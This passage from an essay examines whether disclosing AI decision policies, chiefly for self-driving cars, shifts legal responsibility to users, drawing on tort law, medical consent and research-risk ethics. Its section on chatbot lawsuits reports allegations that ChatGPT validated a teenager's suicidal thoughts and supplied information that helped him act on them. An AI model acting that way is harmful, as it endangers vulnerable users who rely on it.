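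Keeping secondary assumption of risk as a total bar alongside comparative fault would have produced strange results. Stein repeats an example of two men who enter a burning building, one to rescue a child and the other to fetch a favourite hat. Both know the danger and go in willingly. If knowingly accepting a risk bars every claim, the rescuer recovers nothing from whoever negligently started the fire, while a man who carelessly walked in without noticing the smoke loses only part of his award. If comparative fault applies instead, the jury can reduce the award of the man who went back for his hat and leave the rescuer's alone, although courts have disagreed about how to treat plaintiffs who accept a risk reasonably.

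The doctrine survives in most jurisdictions. Stein counts eleven that keep it fully separate from comparative fault and only two states, Massachusetts and Connecticut, that have abolished it entirely by statute. Most of the others have dropped only its secondary form as a bar to recovery.

In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argues that a complete merger would lose something, because consent is a distinct reason for denying compensation and cannot easily be reduced to the victim's fault. A person can consent to a risk without being careless. But Simons would keep a separate defence only where the victim actually prefers the risk and insists on dealing with the person who creates it. An example would be a passenger who turns down a taxi and begs a lift from a friend who keeps telling him that the brakes are bad. Few pedestrians have asked a car company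 to adopt a particular decision policy, so this defence would rarely apply to them.

### Eager users who don't know the danger

People who buy new AI products are often keen to try them, so their use is voluntary, but they rarely understand the dangers. Stein thinks this leaves judges with two bad readings of the defence. On a broad reading, everyone knows that new technology carries risks, and early adopters accepted them for the sake of the benefits, so nearly all users injured by AI would lose. On a narrow reading, a user without training in computer science can hardly appreciate the risks of a system whose workings are opaque even to its makers, so almost no AI company could use the defence.

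She doubts that users know the risks partly because the mathematics is difficult, and partly because developers themselves may not know which rules a model has learned or which situations were missing from its training data. She cites a fatal crash in which a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. If the engineers discover such a gap only when somebody dies, the driver can't have accepted it beforehand. A company that discloses its chosen trade-off between cyclists and passengers still can't disclose a failure it hasn't discovered. Assumption of risk generally doesn't cover product defects the plaintiff didn't know about.

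People can learn more about a technology's risks over time. Courts became more willing to find that people had accepted the risks of trains as trains became familiar, and people might learn from certificates or other users' stories how dangerous an AI system is without learning how it works. But as a technology spreads, using it also becomes less voluntary. The first person in town to buy a self-driving car chooses it freely but knows little about it. Twenty years later, his daughter may know the accident figures well but have no other way to get to work. For the company to rely on acceptance of risk, the same person must know the risk and take it voluntarily at the same time.

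How voluntary an encounter is also depends on who gets hurt. Stein finds the defence strongest against the private user, weaker against guests and workers, and weakest against bystanders. In one factory case, an electrician put his ladder too close to a robot under repair and ignored a warning to move the ladder. The robot knocked him off. The supervisor on shift had almost no training in robots. An appeals court upheld a verdict of more than $3.5 million and the jury's finding that the electrician was only 2 per cent at fault. An Illinois court found it "difficult to visualize" any facts on which the defence would apply to a bystander, although a few courts elsewhere have allowed it.

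Stein would keep the defence but borrow two features from the law of informed consent in medicine. Companies would have to disclose more about the risks, because they know much more than their users. Courts would judge the user's knowledge objectively, by asking what a reasonable person would have understood rather than what the particular plaintiff understood. A company that wanted the defence would have a reason to explain its product properly, and a user couldn't defeat the defence by saying he had never thought about the danger.

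This would give publication more legal weight, since a good disclosure could count against a user who never took it in. It would also bring the defence closer to premise 2, which requires only that people *could* have learned of the policy. In *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) opposes using assumption of risk in AI cases at all. He argues that many people are unaware of the harms AI can cause, and that applying the defence to them would revive the harsh old version that modern courts have abandoned.

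### Who reads the terms

A reasonable user's knowledge depends partly on whether reasonable users read what companies give them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it.

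In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent of the students missed it.

In contract law, clicking "Agree" usually binds a customer who had a fair chance to read the terms, even if he did not read them. Without this rule, hardly any online contract would be valid. But the subjective test for assumption of risk requires actual knowledge, and a click does not show that the customer knew what the terms said. If a company explained its crash policy only in its terms and its customers behaved like the software shoppers, perhaps two in a thousand would open the page.

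These figures are for long legal documents that people encountered while trying to do something else. A short notice on the car's screen before the first trip would surely do better. So the figures are a better argument against burying a decision policy in the terms than against disclosing it at all.

### Why a warning can't replace a safer design

A maker may be liable for an unsafe design even if everyone reads its warning, because American product law has separate rules for inadequate warnings and unsafe designs. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, take both rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A product has a warning defect if it is not reasonably safe because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that could have reduced a foreseeable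 risk. It has a design defect if it is not reasonably safe because the maker did not adopt a reasonable alternative design that could have reduced such a risk. Marchant and Lindor expected makers of self-driving cars to satisfy the duty to warn fairly easily, and thought design defects would matter most.

A comment in the *Restatement* adds that a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design. A maker that can reasonably remove a danger should do so rather than leave a significant risk in place and warn people about it, because some will miss or ignore the warning. An older version of the *Restatement* had allowed sellers to assume that customers would read and heed a warning.

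The Supreme Court of Texas applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Martinez tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger rim, although a label on the tyre warned users never to do so and illustrated the danger. The tyre exploded and injured him. He won because the jury found that the maker could have used a safer design for the tyre's inner edge. If a good warning had been enough to avoid liability, the company would have had no reason to adopt that design.

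Suppose a company sells 50,000 self-driving cars. In heavy traffic they keep only a one-second gap to the vehicle in front, because other drivers tend to cut into a longer one. The company describes this policy in its terms and admits that it makes collisions more likely in the rain. A software update that lengthens the gap in wet weather would cost $6 per car, or $300,000 in all, and would add half a minute to a wet commute. The company's engineers estimate that the update would prevent four serious injuries over the life of the cars, with average losses of $500,000. The company leaves the policy as it is. One of the cars later runs into the back of a van in the rain, and the car's owner, who signed the terms, suffers an injury that the update would have prevented.

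If she never read the terms, the company can't establish the first element of implied acceptance, that she knew of the risk. If she read and understood them, she knew of the risk, but like Smith she had not necessarily agreed to bear it. The terms did not let her choose a longer gap. Her claim for defective design remains strong in either case, because a $300,000 update would have avoided losses of about $2 million with little inconvenience. A jury might assign her 10 per cent of the fault for riding in the rain while fully aware of the policy, which would reduce her award to $450,000.

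The company would have a stronger defense if she had also signed a clear waiver of claims for its negligence. Some courts might enforce it, though others would hold that a firm selling everyday transport can't contract out of basic safety. She could also sue under strict product liability, which a waiver of negligence may not cover. The van driver signed nothing, so neither the terms nor the waiver affects his claim.

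Now suppose the longer gap would double the price of the car, and no other design would reduce the risk. The disclosure would satisfy the company's duty to warn, and her design claim would probably fail. But it would fail because the company had no reasonable alternative, whether or not she had seen the terms.

### Terms of use in court

Chatbot companies have already relied on warnings and terms of use in court. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information that helped him act on them. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists defective design and failure to warn as separate claims, under both strict liability and negligence, so even a perfect warning would answer only some of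 the claims.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued, in a passage PC Gamer quotes, that his own "misuse" and "unauthorised use" had caused or contributed to the harm. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accused him of breaking rules that required him to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and prohibited him from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

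The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. In a statement printed by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI argues that Raine did what its rules forbade. This is not quite assumption of risk, which would mean that he understood a danger and agreed to bear it. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm gives the user very little information about how the chatbot behaves if he breaks it. The rule also shows that the company foresaw such use, and makers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because Raine received them at the relevant moments. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations went on, which a plaintiff would use to attack the design. Raine was also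 a minor, and Stein cites a Florida appeals court that refused to enforce a waiver covering injury to a child.

No court has settled these points in the Raine case yet. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in the Superior Court of California (2026). The Raines had opposed coordination. He paused the suits until a trial judge could take over and did not rule on the terms of use. More suits have followed, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints from a single week in October, eight of them by state attorneys general.

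Other cases have raised related defences. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the ruling in her case means that a chatbot app may count as a product, which would allow design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

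A warning did help OpenAI in a defamation case. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. OpenAI pointed out that its terms warn users that ChatGPT "hallucinates" facts, and that the journalist knew the output was false. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it also relied on a term that makes users responsible for what they generate. A judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but in May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI, partly because of the warnings.

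The warning to users counted against Walters's claim, even though he was a third party who had accepted nothing, for a reason specific to defamation. A false statement damages a reputation only if somebody takes it as fact, so a warning that makes the reader doubt the statement can prevent the harm. A passenger's doubts about a car's safety do not change the injuries of a cyclist it hits.

The British *Consumer Rights Act 2015* bars businesses from using consumer terms or notices to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Under the Act, a person has not voluntarily accepted a risk merely because they agreed to such a term or knew about it, which puts the distinction from *Smith v Baker* into statute. The European Union's new *Product Liability Directive*, which covers software, also forbids makers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. It applies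 to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

California's new rule is narrower. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code (reproduced by FindLaw), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue that the AI acted autonomously, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. They can still argue that the plaintiff was partly at fault, so arguments based on warnings and terms of use remain available.

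### Written trade-offs as evidence

Publishing a trade-off can also weaken the company's legal position, because it proves the company knew about the danger and chose to accept it. Lawyers usually illustrate this with the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

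At the trial in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the plaintiffs showed that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the tank's weakness. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. In 1981 the Court of Appeal upheld that sum and condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

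The jurors in *Grimshaw* never saw the Ford memo at the centre of many accounts of the case. The memo compared $137 million, the cost of an $11 modification to 12.5 million vehicles, with $49.5 million, the value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, with each death valued at $200,000. As Gary Schwartz (1991) showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, Ford wrote it for the federal road safety regulator, about fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, and took the value of a life from the regulator's figures. The jurors punished Ford on other evidence that it had known of the danger and put off a cheap repair.

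Ford had not published its reasoning to its customers, and a company that did could fairly say that it had hidden nothing. That ought to carry some weight when a jury considers punishment. But the company would also have given the plaintiff's lawyers evidence they otherwise have to find in its files.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to evidence of a company's risk analysis in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service accounts of a car maker whose vehicles had a fatal defect. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save, and Viscusi varied the value the company placed on a life. The mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had done the analysis. They also tended to award more when the company had put a higher value on life,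 although a company that does so will install more safety equipment. One likely explanation is anchoring, in which jurors who have just read a large figure use it as a starting point for their award.

These reactions fit badly with the law of design defects, under which a court compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. A careful company makes the same comparison before it sells the car, and jurors may then punish it for doing so. Mock jurors who read a short description and decide alone are only a rough guide to real trials, where lawyers argue and jurors deliberate. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from such results that it is safer not to write down the calculation, let alone publish it.

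Research on automated vehicles suggests that blame also depends on who was driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a person and a machine share control, and found the pattern stated in the title. Fully self-driving cars may attract more blame. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues described crashes in which another driver was at fault. People still tended to hold the maker of the blameless car more liable if the car was driving itself, apparently because they imagined how a better machine might have avoided the crash. A published policy would give such people a specific alternative to imagine, since anyone who reads that the car keeps a one-second gap can ask why it did not keep a two-second gap.

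## Consent to risk in medicine and its limits

A surgeon has to explain the danger before operating, whereas a car company that pleads assumption of risk has to prove after the crash that its customer understood the danger. Medical disclosure serves only to prepare a particular patient to make a decision, and she can ask questions, refuse, or change her mind. The surgeon's permission to operate comes from her decision, so a surgeon who has disclosed everything but received no answer still may not operate.

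### What a doctor has to tell

In 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended removing the back part of a vertebra. Spence knew that about one in a hundred such operations led to paralysis, but he didn't mention the risk. When Canterbury's mother asked by phone whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form after the surgery. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. At the trial nine years later he still needed crutches.

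The surgeon in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) testified that mentioning the risk might scare patients away from surgery they needed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this as a general excuse for silence and ordered a new trial. Most American courts had asked only whether other doctors would customarily have disclosed the risk, which let the profession decide what patients had a right to know. The D.C. Circuit instead required doctors to disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding on the treatment. Doctors must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but they may skip dangers that people already know about, such as infection.

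The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall, and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Staff can usually free the baby, but about one such case in 500 injures the nerves of the arm, and fewer than one in 1,000 cause cerebral palsy or death. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, never mentioned shoulder dystocia. It happened, and the baby developed cerebral palsy after twelve minutes with too little oxygen. The court held that McLellan should have warned Montgomery and discussed a caesarean with her.

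McLellan had something very like a decision policy. She normally offered diabetic mothers a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh at least 4.5 kilograms, and lowered the threshold to 4 kilograms for Montgomery because she was small. She ignored the scan's 10 per cent margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic mothers. She did not mention shoulder dystocia because she expected that any woman who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, and she thought caesareans were not in the mothers' interests.

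If McLellan had published all this on the clinic's website, other obstetricians could have criticised the thresholds, and a few patients might have read them. She would still have had a duty to discuss Montgomery's fear that the baby was too big, which Montgomery had raised more than once. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. In an Australian case that the judges followed, the risk was blindness in one eye, and the patient was already blind in the other. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or getting her signature. A patient can also choose not to hear about the risks.

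These rules shift some responsibility to the patient. A patient who agrees to surgery after being told of a 1 per cent risk of paralysis, and is then paralysed even though the surgeon operated competently, generally has no complaint. This is medicine's best support for the idea that disclosure can make a harm legitimate. But disclosure has this effect only through the patient's decision. Under the American test, a doctor who wrongly conceals a risk is liable for the concealment only if a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused the treatment after hearing of it.

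### What a signature cannot do

Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA medical center in 1956, in great pain and under sedation. He signed a form that released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow took over the case when he died. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant.

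The California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963) nevertheless held the release void, because the contract affected the public interest. The judges listed the characteristics of such contracts, and said that a contract needs only some of them:

- The business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- Its service is of great importance to the public, and some people can't do without it.
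- It offers the service to anyone who meets its standards.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses a standard contract, and customers can't pay a reasonable extra fee to keep their protection against negligence.
- The customer is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

The hospital had all six characteristics. A patient being admitted can't negotiate the terms or easily find another hospital. The university argued that damages would divert a charity's money from medical research, and that nobody had yet set standards of care for experimental treatment. The judges replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take into account that the treatment was experimental.

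A driverless taxi service would probably have all six characteristics too. Many passengers need it to get to work, nobody negotiates the terms in the app, and the passenger can't take the wheel. The California Supreme Court still allowed private deals in which one side is paid to bear a risk, so a taxi company might offer a lower fare with a waiver and a higher fare without one. That would remove one of the six characteristics but leave the other five.

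American rules for research on human subjects go further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a consent form may not include language that waives or appears to waive volunteers' legal rights, or that releases the researchers from liability for negligence. The form must begin with the key reasons for and against taking part, and must state that volunteers can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, researchers must also promise to pass on significant new findings that might change a volunteer's mind. That promise would be demanding for a company that changes its cars' behaviour with a software update every few weeks.

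The same rules require researchers to publish the consent form of a federally supported clinical trial on a government website, but only after recruitment has closed. Publication helps outsiders check what the researchers told their volunteers, but by then the volunteers have already consented on the basis of a conversation.

### Weighing the risk before asking anyone

An honest consent form does not make a study with unreasonable risks acceptable. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research ethics, has to approve the study before researchers ask anyone to join. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the board to find that the study minimises risk, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce, and that subjects are selected fairly. Informed consent is a separate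 requirement on the same list, so meeting it does not satisfy the others. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

Suppose a research team wants kidney tissue from 200 patients. The review board would first consider whether the team could use tissue from biopsies the patients need anyway, which would add almost no risk. If the patients would need an extra biopsy for research, the board has to count the risks of that biopsy, but not the risks of treatment they would receive anyway. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) cites estimates of the risk of death that range from about 3 in 1,000 procedures to 1 in 8,000. If 50 extra biopsies would answer the question as well as 200, the board should not approve 200, even if all 200 patients would gladly consent.

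A car company that relies on publishing its policy to make the resulting harms legitimate is like a medical researcher who hands out consent forms without first going to an ethics board. In the invented town, such a board would have wanted to know why the company chose policy P over policy Q before anyone printed a poster.

### Whether willing adults may accept any risk

Some risks may be too great for volunteers to accept, even if the study is valuable and they understand it. People disagree about this most sharply over human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. The volunteers often get no medical benefit.

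Controlled human infection trials have been very safe so far. A review of 276 trials between 1980 and 2021, with more than 15,000 participants, found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage (cited in Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*). But researchers have begun to consider riskier trials, with new pathogens, older volunteers, or infections that can become chronic.

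Most regulations set no maximum risk for consenting adults, but some ethical codes do. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, rules out experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the experimenters are also subjects. Under international guidelines from 2016, some risks are unjustifiable even if the research has great value and competent adults would agree to take part.

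The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), opposes any absolute limit on the risk that research volunteers may accept. He thinks public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives, and that a study meets both aims if the value of the knowledge outweighs the risk and the volunteers give informed consent. Opponents of a limit can also cite living kidney donation to strangers, which has saved thousands of lives. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* recounts that such donation was not allowed until the 1960s, ostensibly to protect the donors, because others feared that anyone who wanted to donate must be deranged.

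Segal and Wendler argue for an upper limit on the risk a study may pose to its participants. They imagine a study that enrols ten adults, gives each a 50 per cent risk of death, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths, but they think the study would still be wrong. They reject the common explanation that it would damage public trust in research. If that were the only problem, researchers could avoid it by running the study in private or while a war distracted the public.

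Segal and Wendler's own explanation is that consent has limits. A person's agreement can't make it permissible for someone to enslave him or play Russian roulette with a gun to his head. They give two possible reasons. One is that people make mistakes, and a power to permit such things would do them far more harm through mistakes than good in the rare cases where it was useful. The other is that treating someone as able to permit severe harm fails to respect him, because respect includes taking seriously his interest in staying alive. Neither reason prevents people from consenting to bad bargains or real sacrifices. Segal and Wendler conclude that adults can consent to a research biopsy because its risk is comparable to that of donating a kidney, which kills about 3 to 6 donors in 10,000. They don't give a number for the highest risk a person can consent to.

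The obvious objection to a cap on risk is that it is paternalistic. Robert Steel, whose work Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues discuss, denies that protecting volunteers from a poor choice can justify a cap, so long as the study's goals and its way of choosing subjects are sensitive to the values of those who enrol. A defender of the cap can reply that it restricts the researcher, who has to infect the volunteer and owes them a duty of care. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists this relationship among the proposed grounds for a cap. The reply only partly succeeds, because the researcher owes this duty for the sake of the volunteer, who wants to go ahead.

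The objection also has a consequence that most of its supporters would not accept. A board that rejects a pointless but dangerous study to protect the volunteers overrides their choice, just as a ceiling on risk does. Someone who opposes all paternalism would therefore have to let researchers infect willing people for very little benefit. Chappell avoids this result by giving independent weight to the overall good.

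It is also doubtful that Segal and Wendler's example requires a ceiling. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a proposal by Williams and colleagues under which the benefit must rise much faster than the risk. For high-risk studies the required ratio of expected benefit to expected harm is

$$1000x^2 : 1$$

where x is the risk to each participant in per cent (any high risk below 1 per cent counts as 1). At a 10 per cent risk of death the ratio is 100,000 to 1. At 50 per cent it is 2.5 million to 1, so with five expected deaths the imagined study would have to save 12.5 million lives on average. Since its chance of success is only 1 in 10,000, a success would have to save 125 billion lives, many times the population of the world. A rule without a ceiling therefore rejects the study as well. To show that no benefit could ever be enough, one would need an example in which the benefit was both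 enormous and nearly certain, and many people would then hesitate to turn the volunteers away.

People who want a numerical limit on risk have trouble justifying one. David Resnik has proposed that no participant should face more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. This is close to an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95. But an ordinary car ride carries a risk of up to 1 in 300,000, so comparisons with driving can support very different limits depending on whether one counts a single ride or a lifetime.

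Under policy P, a pedestrian or cyclist in the invented town has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 7,500. That is close to the lowest estimate for a kidney biopsy and far below Resnik's limit, so an adult could validly consent to a risk of that size for a good purpose. But the company never asked these people for consent, and even philosophers who reject every limit on research risk rely on the volunteer's actual consent.

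### What patients hear about AI

Texas has some of the broadest rules on telling patients about AI. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a law in effect since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, but does not specify how. A second law has required a conspicuous written notice since January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. Patients must get the notice before or at the time of the interaction, or as soon as reasonably practicable in an emergency. Holland & Knight (2025) explain that the notice should help patients decide, for example, whether to go to a different provider. A notice given after emergency treatment is too late to help with that decision.

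Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. Italy requires it whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026). *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (2025) points out that clinicians in several other jurisdictions have no legal duty to mention AI. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) reports that patients rarely learn when AI has contributed materially to a finding.

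Not all patients want to be told when their doctor uses AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told because the AI would have influenced the doctor's opinion. Experts disagree too. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour telling patients, while physicians worried about paperwork and overwhelming them. One participant asked whether surgeons should then need permission for their choice of sutures.

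The materiality test reasonably excuses doctors from discussing sutures, since few patients would decide differently because of one. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) applies the test to AI. A doctor need not tell patients that software corrected the grammar of a text the doctor approved, but should tell them if an AI estimated their personal risk or ranked their treatment options.

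Patients who are told only that the hospital uses AI don't learn what kind of mistake the system tends to make, which may matter most to them. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes a fuller disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. Staff tell the patient that an AI system will assist the clinician and give her a short label listing the system's main limitations, such as weaker performance in people over 75. They then ask her to explain in her own words what the AI adds, and offer her a review by humans alone without penalty.

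### A triage model for strokes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency patients with headache, dizziness or weakness get an immediate brain scan. In this invented example, the hospital sees 10,000 such patients a year, 200 of whom are having a stroke, and it can choose between two settings for the model.

| Setting | Strokes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 2,940 |
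| Published | 30 | 980 |

The hospital picks the second setting and publishes its reason. It has one scanner, and under the cautious setting a long queue of false alarms would delay treatment for patients whose strokes the model catches. The hospital accepts one more missed stroke for every 98 false alarms it avoids.

A 45-year-old woman arrives at the hospital dizzy but fully alert, having never seen its website. If a nurse explains the model and its setting, she can agree to let it assess her or ask for a doctor instead, and she can change her mind while she waits. The model has a 3 in 1,000 chance of missing a stroke in a patient like her, compared with 1 in 1,000 under the cautious setting. The difference is small, but a stroke can disable her for life and a doctor is down the corridor, so a reasonable patient might well want to know. The nurse would have even more reason to mention the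 difference after learning that the woman's sister had a stroke at 40.

If she chooses the model and it misses her stroke even though everyone did their job properly, she has accepted that risk, and the hospital is in a much better position than if it had kept the setting secret. This assumes she had a real alternative, which a review by humans alone would not be if it meant waiting six hours.

The patient's agreement does not cover carelessness. Suppose the hospital learned in March that the model was missing strokes in younger women, and by June had neither fixed the problem nor warned the staff. She had accepted only the risk of a model working as described. In California, even a signed release would not protect the hospital from liability for this negligence.

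She also can't consent to the setting on behalf of other patients, who might have refused it. She may get a scan by asking for one, but if all 10,000 patients asked, the queue would be longer than under the cautious setting. The UK Supreme Court observed that the treatment on offer now depends partly on administrators' decisions about resources, which people can in principle challenge under public law. The hospital therefore has to defend its setting as a fair and sensible use of the scanner, much as the bodies that allocate donated organs have to defend their rankings. That defence would be weak if the hospital could easily have afforded a second scanner, however many patients had agreed to the model.

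The man in the next chair turns out to be having a stroke, and he can't speak or understand what people say to him. Doctors may treat him without his consent because he can't decide and delay would harm him, although the D.C. Circuit says they should try to reach a relative if there is time. That exception depends on urgency, but the hospital chose the model's setting months before he arrived, when it had plenty of time to consult the people who might need the scanner.

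## People who were never asked

The woman in the emergency department could accept the triage model's risk for herself, but not for the other 9,999 patients. Likewise, a passenger in a self-driving taxi can't accept its risk for the people it passes. If she accepts the company's terms and the taxi hits a cyclist, she may have weakened her own claim for a sprained neck, but not the cyclist's claim for his broken leg. That claim belongs to him, and he never authorised her to give it up. The company can't rely on assumption of risk against him either, because that defence requires the injured person himself to have accepted the danger.

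The terms can still change who pays in the end. Suppose they contain an indemnity, a promise by the passenger to reimburse the company for whatever it owes to people outside the car. If the cyclist's losses are $80,000, the company pays the cyclist and then collects the money from the passenger, provided a court enforces the promise, which it might well refuse to do against a consumer. The cyclist gets the same amount either way. A company might also ask its customers to give up claims for injuries they suffer as pedestrians, but that clause would bind only people who had opened the app.

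### How danger moves between road users

A change that makes a car safer for its passengers often moves the danger to strangers outside it. Suppose a company's cars pass between a truck and a cyclist 100 million times a year, and its engineers move the cars' path 30 centimetres further from the truck and closer to the cyclist. In this invented example, one in twenty collisions with a truck seriously injures somebody in the car, and one in two collisions with a cyclist seriously injures the cyclist.

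| Per year | Old path | New path |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with trucks | 40 | 20 |
| Collisions with cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Occupants seriously injured | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 10 | 15 |

Collisions fall from 60 to 50, which the company could truthfully advertise as an improvement, but serious injuries rise from 12 to 16. No one could detect the change from a single crash, because the cars also hit cyclists on the old path.

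Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan call this the statistical trolley problem. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019), they compare it with bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of their cars. Bull bars protect the car but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. The European Union restricted them even though they are about as well disclosed as a policy can be, since anyone on the pavement can see them.

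In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked a representative sample of Germans how cars should distribute this kind of risk. Participants saw interactive pictures of traffic situations and chose how the car should drive. They did more than minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

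People answer differently when the question is about certain death. In one of the earlier surveys reported in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. A slightly higher chance of injury is presumably easier to accept than a car that would kill you in an emergency. Survey answers also commit people to nothing, so people might be less generous when buying a car. Still, the German answers make it harder for a company to claim that its customers insist on being protected whatever the risk to others.

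### "Save the one in the car"

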